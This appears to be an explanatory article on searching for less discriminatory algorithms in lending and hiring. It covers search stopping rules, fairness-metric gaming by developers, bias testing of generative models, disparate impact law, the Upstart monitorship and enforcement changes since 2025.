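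The expected benefit of training one more model is the chance that it beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The lender knows neither number, but it can set an upper limit on both. The improvement cannot exceed the best model's current gap, since a gap cannot shrink below zero. After *t* models, the chance of beating the best is at most 1 − ((*t* − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(*t* − 1)), where δ is the risk of error that the lender accepts. With δ at 5%, this limit is about 11% after 60 models and 1% after 1,000. If the best model has a gap of 10 percentage points, as model B does, the expected benefit of one more model is at most 1.1 points after 60 models and 0.1 after 1,000. The limit holds however long the search lasts, so the lender can decide after each model whether to continue, and can show its calculation to a court.

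In practice the gains run out sooner. Hays and colleagues trained about four million models on public data about income, employment and mortgages. The gap often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each additional model reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases fewer than 10 models were enough. Their stopping rule typically ended the search tens of models later than it would have with perfect information, and later still on the mortgage data. Renting the computing power would cost about $165.

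Those figures make the method look better than it is, because each model was trained on at most 3,000 records. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands or millions, so their models would probably vary less and cost more to train. The guarantee also assumes that luck plays at least as large a part in later record-low gaps as in earlier ones. It covers only the kind of retraining that the lender chose, so it can show that another thousand random forests are not worth training, but not whether the lender should have predicted something else. The lender would therefore do better to put the effort it saves into other stages of the pipeline.

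The search is also harder because lenders learn who repays only among the people they approve. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adapts a statistical test to this case. The test starts from the assumption that no less discriminatory alternative exists and checks whether the limited data are strong enough to reject that assumption. An alternative qualifies only if it is at least as accurate for both groups, a stricter condition than equal accuracy overall.

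### Choosing a test that the model passes

Everything so far depends on measuring the gap honestly. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) warn in *D-Hacking* that developers can, deliberately or not, arrive at a test that shows little discrimination even though the model discriminates in use. The lender might try 100 models and several ways of dividing its data, then report the combination that shows the least discrimination, a result that will be partly luck. Columbia University's Data Science Institute (2022) had already proposed a project to check whether the fairest model on a developer's own data could do worse on new data.

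A developer can also make a model look fairer by changing how fairness is measured, without changing the model. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes developers who run many fairness measures and report only the ones the model passes, or who add or remove sensitive attributes from the analysis. In a case study on predicting public health coverage, *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) found that decisions about evaluation alone could produce vastly different fairness scores for the same model. The paper recommends running every reasonable combination of choices and reporting the full range of results, so that nobody can report only a favorable one.

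Laufer and colleagues point out that two models may look identical during development and differ only on later data. A critic who has seen those data can then present the model the lender rejected as the one it should have used. This is another reason for the court to look at what the lender knew when it chose its model.

### Generative models

A tester can count a lending model's approvals, but a chatbot produces text, and often somebody else makes the decision. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues including Black, 2024) uses four experiments to show how ordinary tests can miss discrimination in generative systems.

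In one experiment, language models summarised 250 invented résumés for a social work job. Each résumé appeared four times, with a stereotypically white, Black, Asian or Hispanic name. A standard score for summaries, which counts the words they share with a reference text, differed by no more than 0.02 between groups. A developer would probably have chosen Llama-2-7B, which had the highest average score. But when another language model acted as the hiring manager and read Llama's summaries, it chose white candidates for interviews at a rate 5% higher than Black or Hispanic candidates with the same résumé. With Gemma-2-2B, the largest gap was under 2%. Gemma also treated the groups more evenly in the tone and length of its summaries and in how often they mentioned relevant qualities, so a test designed for this task could have identified the less discriminatory model. The experiment shows that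 a model's summaries can score almost equally across groups and still lead to different interview rates, though a simulated manager is weak evidence about real ones.

The other experiments showed that results depend heavily on the test conditions. Zollo and colleagues used seven language models to write 1,000 provocative questions each, and compared how often four chatbots gave offensive answers about women. Llama3-8B did worst overall, but it looked best when Mistral-7B wrote the questions. In another test, Gemma-2-2B seemed more biased against gay people than the larger Gemma-2-9B when the question came first, but less biased when the question followed a conversation about maths or health. These models are small and now old, so the rankings no longer matter much. But developers can still D-hack by choosing which model writes the questions and how long the conversation lasts. Zollo and colleagues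 recommend using several sets of questions and publishing the code and prompts.

Users can also change a system after the developer has tested it. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3 has a setting that controls how freely it departs from familiar images. At the lowest value tested, pictures of white, Black, Asian and Latina women received similar scores for sexual content. From the middle of the range upwards, the scores for Latina women were much higher, while the scores for the other groups barely changed. A developer who tested only the lowest value would have missed this difference. Zollo and colleagues suggest looking for risky settings in advance, warning users about them, and combining tests run by developers, deploying companies and users.

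## Discrimination law as a means of enforcement

A lender that has found model B, with its smaller gap, may still prefer model A. Disparate impact law can change that, because a court can hold a lender liable for keeping a model when a less discriminatory one would do the same job. The abstract NeurIPS published connects the pipeline method to this doctrine. Developers can use the method to find alternatives, and they can face legal costs if they don't look for them.

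### The three-step test

The Supreme Court created the disparate impact doctrine in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company's education and testing requirements kept a disproportionate number of Black workers out of its better jobs. The Court held that such requirements were unlawful unless business necessity justified them, even if the employer had not intended to discriminate. Lower courts later applied the same reasoning to housing and credit.

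| Question | Who usually has to prove it | The lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| Does the practice burden a protected group more? | The person suing | The lender approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants |
| Does the practice serve a legitimate need? | The company | The model predicts missed payments |
| Would a less discriminatory alternative serve that need? | The person suing | Another model predicts them about as well, with a smaller gap |

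The burden of justification depends on the statute. An employer must show that its practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. For a test, this usually means statistical evidence that the test measures something the job requires. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must show that its practice "meets a legitimate business need".

US agencies that enforce employment discrimination law use the **four-fifths rule** to judge whether a gap is large enough to worry about. They generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of a disparity. The lender's ratio of 0.70 is below this threshold. In the earlier example, model B would pass at 0.82 and model A would fail at 0.50. This is only a rule of thumb, since a smaller gap can still be unlawful and a company can justify a larger one. Courts also consider whether chance could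 explain the gap, and they disagree about whether a plaintiff must show that the gap is large enough to matter in practice.

### The argument for a duty to search

A rejected applicant will struggle to prove that a better model exists, because she would need the lender's model, its training data and a record of its choices, as well as the skill and computing power to run her own search. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), which Black, Koepke and Kim wrote with Solon Barocas and Mingwei Hsu, argues that the lender should have to search instead. Black was a presenter at the tutorial, and Koepke and Kim were panellists.

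Their argument starts from model multiplicity. If a model has a gap between groups, an equally accurate model with a smaller gap almost always exists. Developers are unlikely to find it by accident, because each decision, such as which inputs to use, rules out many possible models before anyone has tested them. But developers already train and compare many candidates, so they can measure each one's gap with little extra work. On this view, the law should therefore require companies to make a reasonable search for a model with a smaller gap before they use one for hiring, housing or credit.

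Courts could make this search part of the company's burden of justification. A lender can hardly call a model "necessary" if a modest search would have found an equally good one with a smaller gap. The lender would have to produce records of its search, such as tests of different combinations of inputs. The applicant could reply that the search was inadequate, and she could still win by finding an alternative the lender had missed.

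Black and colleagues present this as a small change to the law, but the precedents are mixed. In 1971 a federal appeals court required an employer to show that it had no acceptable alternative. Under federal guidelines from 1978, employers who validate a test should make "a reasonable effort" to find alternatives. In 1993 another appeals court rejected a pizza company's ban on beards, because the company could have exempted men with a skin condition, more common among Black men, that makes shaving difficult.

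In 1975 the Supreme Court treated a less discriminatory alternative as something for the worker to show, and Congress added a version of that framework to the employment statute in 1991. The federal housing department placed the burden on plaintiffs in 2013 so that neither side would have to prove a negative. Black and colleagues answer that a company can document a reasonable search without proving that no better model exists. Their case is strongest in employment, where the guidelines already mention a search. In housing, they accept that the government would probably need to change its rules. No court had decided the question for algorithms when they wrote.

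Black and colleagues also want regulators to impose the duty directly. Most proposals for audits and impact assessments require companies to document a disparity but not to do anything about it. New York City's Local Law 144 has the same weakness. A regulator could require companies to search for a better model and use it, without waiting for a rejected applicant to sue. Black and colleagues suggested the FTC rulemaking mentioned in the tutorial's abstract as one way to do this.

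### Objections to the duty

A group of employment lawyers had also considered model multiplicity in 2019 and reached a different conclusion. They thought it unfair to hold an employer liable for missing an alternative it did not know about, since nobody can be sure of finding the best model. They would impose liability only if the employer had "actually considered and rejected" the alternative, although a court could still order changes for the future. This rule protects employers who avoid looking for alternatives as well as careful ones. A duty to search removes the advantage of not looking, but judges must then decide how much searching is enough.

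**Equal performance** is hard to define because equally accurate models, such as A and B, may not be equally profitable. A lender could reasonably insist that an alternative approve no more bad borrowers, or carry the same overall credit risk. Black and colleagues say that alternatives will still exist under such conditions, but each added condition leaves fewer. If a company could define performance as net revenue, it could reject almost any alternative. Black and colleagues would therefore require the company to justify both its performance measure and the margin within which it treats two models as equal.

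The law does not settle this margin. Some courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective", while others have accepted one that is comparably effective. Black and colleagues require equal accuracy to show that alternatives exist even under a strict definition. They think the law should sometimes require a slightly less accurate model if it greatly reduces the gap.

The company would pay for the search. How much it should spend would depend on what each step costs, what its industry usually does and how large the disparity is. At a minimum, it would need data on applicants' race and sex, tests before and after launch, a process for finding and adopting alternatives, and a written reason for stopping. Collecting the data can be difficult, because US rules generally forbid lenders to ask about race outside mortgages and some business loans. Lenders often estimate race from surnames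 and addresses, which introduces errors.

The decision to stop searching could determine the outcome of a case. FairPlay, a company that tests lending models, found no suitable alternative in 100 searches but found some in 300. A lender that had stopped at 100 could honestly say it had looked and found nothing. A court would have to decide whether stopping there was reasonable, and a stopping rule like the one Hays and colleagues propose would at least give the court a calculation to examine.

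Another objection is that the search is itself discriminatory. A developer who rejects model A because it approves too few Black applicants is making a decision with race in mind. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because nearly everyone due for promotion was white. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had unlawfully discriminated against those who had done well.

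Black and colleagues reply that the firefighters had spent time and money preparing for an exam they had already taken, whereas nobody is entitled to expect a lender to use a particular model. The Court also said that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to all races before giving it. Black and colleagues also distinguish the search from the college admissions policies that the Court struck down in 2023. Those policies could change the result for an individual because of race, but a lender can use race to compare models without including it in the model it chooses.

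This is a good distinction, but no court has tested it on a search of this kind, and it is weaker for some techniques than others. Black and colleagues acknowledge that using race during training raises unresolved legal questions, which is one reason they prefer to compare finished models.

If a model should not be used at all, a search for less discriminatory versions of it should not excuse its use. Tenant-screening systems, for example, rely on criminal records, eviction records and credit scores, all of which reflect past discrimination. Black and colleagues think a landlord should not be able to defend such a system by pointing to a search through hundreds of slightly different versions.

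### The Upstart investigation

Upstart's partner banks make loans using its model, which predicts whether borrowers will default or repay early. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged otherwise similar applicants more if they had attended certain colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the findings. That December it signed an agreement with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), under which Relman Colfax would test the model as a neutral monitor.

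Before the tests began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group ranked level with the others on average.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports that the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants, a gap that chance could not easily explain. Relman Colfax, the monitor, had chosen 90% as a more cautious threshold than four-fifths. No individual input seemed to be acting as a proxy for race, so a lender that checked only for proxies would have missed the disparity. Upstart called such gaps "an industry-wide challenge" and blamed decades of racial inequality, according to National Mortgage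 News' *Upstart says its improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

The monitor searched for alternatives by training models on many subsets of the original inputs and adjusting the training settings. It ruled out any alternative that created a significant new disparity for another group. Black and colleagues report that it found several candidates. One reduced the disparities for Black and Hispanic applicants and scored within 10 points of the original on Upstart's measure of error. Another reduced them further but scored only within 20 points.

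#### The dispute over equivalence

Upstart and the monitor disagreed about whether a model that scored slightly worse was good enough. Upstart estimated error by dividing its loan records into five parts and testing on each part a model trained on the other four. The results varied from part to part. Relman Colfax calculated that, on similar data, the average would have a 68% chance of landing within 10 points of the reported figure. Upstart had accepted that uncertainty when it launched the model, so the monitor argued that an alternative within the same range should also meet Upstart's needs.

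Upstart instead compared the two models on the same parts of the data, which is the better way to find out whether one is more accurate. If an alternative does slightly worse on nearly every part, the difference is probably real, even if both models' scores vary widely from part to part.

But a real difference can still be too small to matter. The monitor examined this by training a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on other loans from that period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of five parts of the later data. This evidence is useful but imperfect, because the monitor had used later records, including the 2019 loans, to decide which inputs to remove, which could have made the alternative look better than it was.

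The monitor also argued that a company cannot plausibly reject a small loss of accuracy if it tolerates the same loss elsewhere. Upstart's practice partly supports its objection to the loss. It typically required an average gain of only 1 point to justify updating its model, so a loss of up to 10 points may have mattered to it. Upstart added that it depends on money from lenders and investors, who care a great deal about accuracy.

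#### How the investigation ended

Upstart had replaced the model by the time the monitor published its findings in September 2022, almost two years after the agreement. The monitor could only recommend that Upstart apply the same method to later versions. Upstart adopted most of the recommendations, including the 90% threshold for starting a search, but not the 10-point range. It said it had also developed a more effective search technique, which it planned to use for disparities below 80%. The monitor wanted Upstart to use any such technique below 90%, and did not check how well the new one worked.

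The investigation ended in March 2024 without agreement. In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor, Relman Colfax, accepted that a court might side with Upstart. It also warned that companies will rarely adopt a fairer model if it has to match the original exactly, and that even elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing".

Black and colleagues use the case to show that a search can succeed and that developers should search early. The delay supports their argument, especially since Upstart was cooperating. The case is weaker evidence that a model can be made fairer without losing any accuracy. Relman Colfax says that some loss is common in its experience, because developers have already tuned the original model to do well on the chosen measure. Koepke and Hsu, who co-wrote the article, had advised the NAACP Legal Defense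 Fund during the investigation, although they drew only on the public reports. All the parties asked regulators to clarify when a company should adopt a less discriminatory model.

### Federal enforcement since 2025

Some agencies had begun to do so. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, warned that employers could be liable if they rejected a less discriminatory algorithm they had considered during development. It removed this guidance from its website in January 2025, after President Trump returned to office.

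That April, in Executive Order 14281, Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority and review their pending cases. According to the order, the doctrine makes employers consider race to avoid being sued, even when they have not discriminated. This is partly true, since a company can reduce its legal risk by narrowing a gap it might have been able to justify. But a gap alone does not make a company liable under the three-step test.

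In September 2025 the EEOC moved to close its remaining disparate impact complaints. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, proposed to declare that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate impact claims. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil rights rules for organisations that receive federal money.

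These changes affect some fields more than others. Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into employment law, so a president cannot repeal it, and workers can still sue. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it also applies to housing. Its place in credit law is less certain, because the Court has never directly decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, and lenders have relied heavily on the regulators' interpretation. The legal pressure to search is therefore least secure in lending, even though the best-documented search took place at a lender.

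Black and Kim returned to the subject in June 2025 with a tutorial on discrimination law under the Trump administration. They gave it at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, with Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, both former chairs of the EEOC. According to its abstract, companies were abandoning work to reduce bias in AI and academics were changing their research plans, although the law probably did not require many of these changes.

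Employment law gives good grounds for continuing to test software for bias. An employer is still liable for a disparity it cannot justify, and *Ricci* allows it to design a fairer test before using it. An employer that stops testing its software remains liable and loses evidence it might need to defend itself. But an employer may now worry more about a federal investigation into its efforts to reduce bias than about one into the bias itself, and even with a sound legal argument it would still bear the burden of being investigated.

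### States and private lawsuits

Some states have continued to enforce the doctrine. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest's model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average loan default rate at applicants' colleges. The allegation resembles the original complaint about Upstart, and the settlement shows that a state can pursue such a case without federal help. In December 2025 New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules that also cover automated decisions.

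States have also passed new laws. FAccT's 2025 programme describes a Colorado law meant to reduce bias when private companies use AI for high-stakes decisions, and notes that at least 14 other states had considered similar bills.

The leading private case concerns Workday, whose software many employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued it in 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through its system. Workday argued that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed, on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday and made it their agent. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination.

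In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Neither ruling found that the software discriminates. But if the theory holds, a software vendor could be liable for a disparity across many employers at once. A vendor is also better placed than its customers to search for an alternative, because it builds the model.

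### The Federal Trade Commission

In August 2022, the FTC began the rulemaking cited in the tutorial's abstract by asking for comments on commercial surveillance and data security, including discrimination by algorithms. It had not proposed a rule when its leadership changed in January 2025. Black and colleagues had hoped that such a rule would treat failing to take reasonable measures against algorithmic discrimination as an unfair trade practice.

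The FTC has used its existing powers instead. Eight days after the tutorial, it announced a settlement that banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security. It alleged that the company's system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, more often in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). A settlement like Rite Aid's binds only the company that signs it, whereas a rule could have required every lender, landlord and employer under the agency's authority to search for a less discriminatory model.
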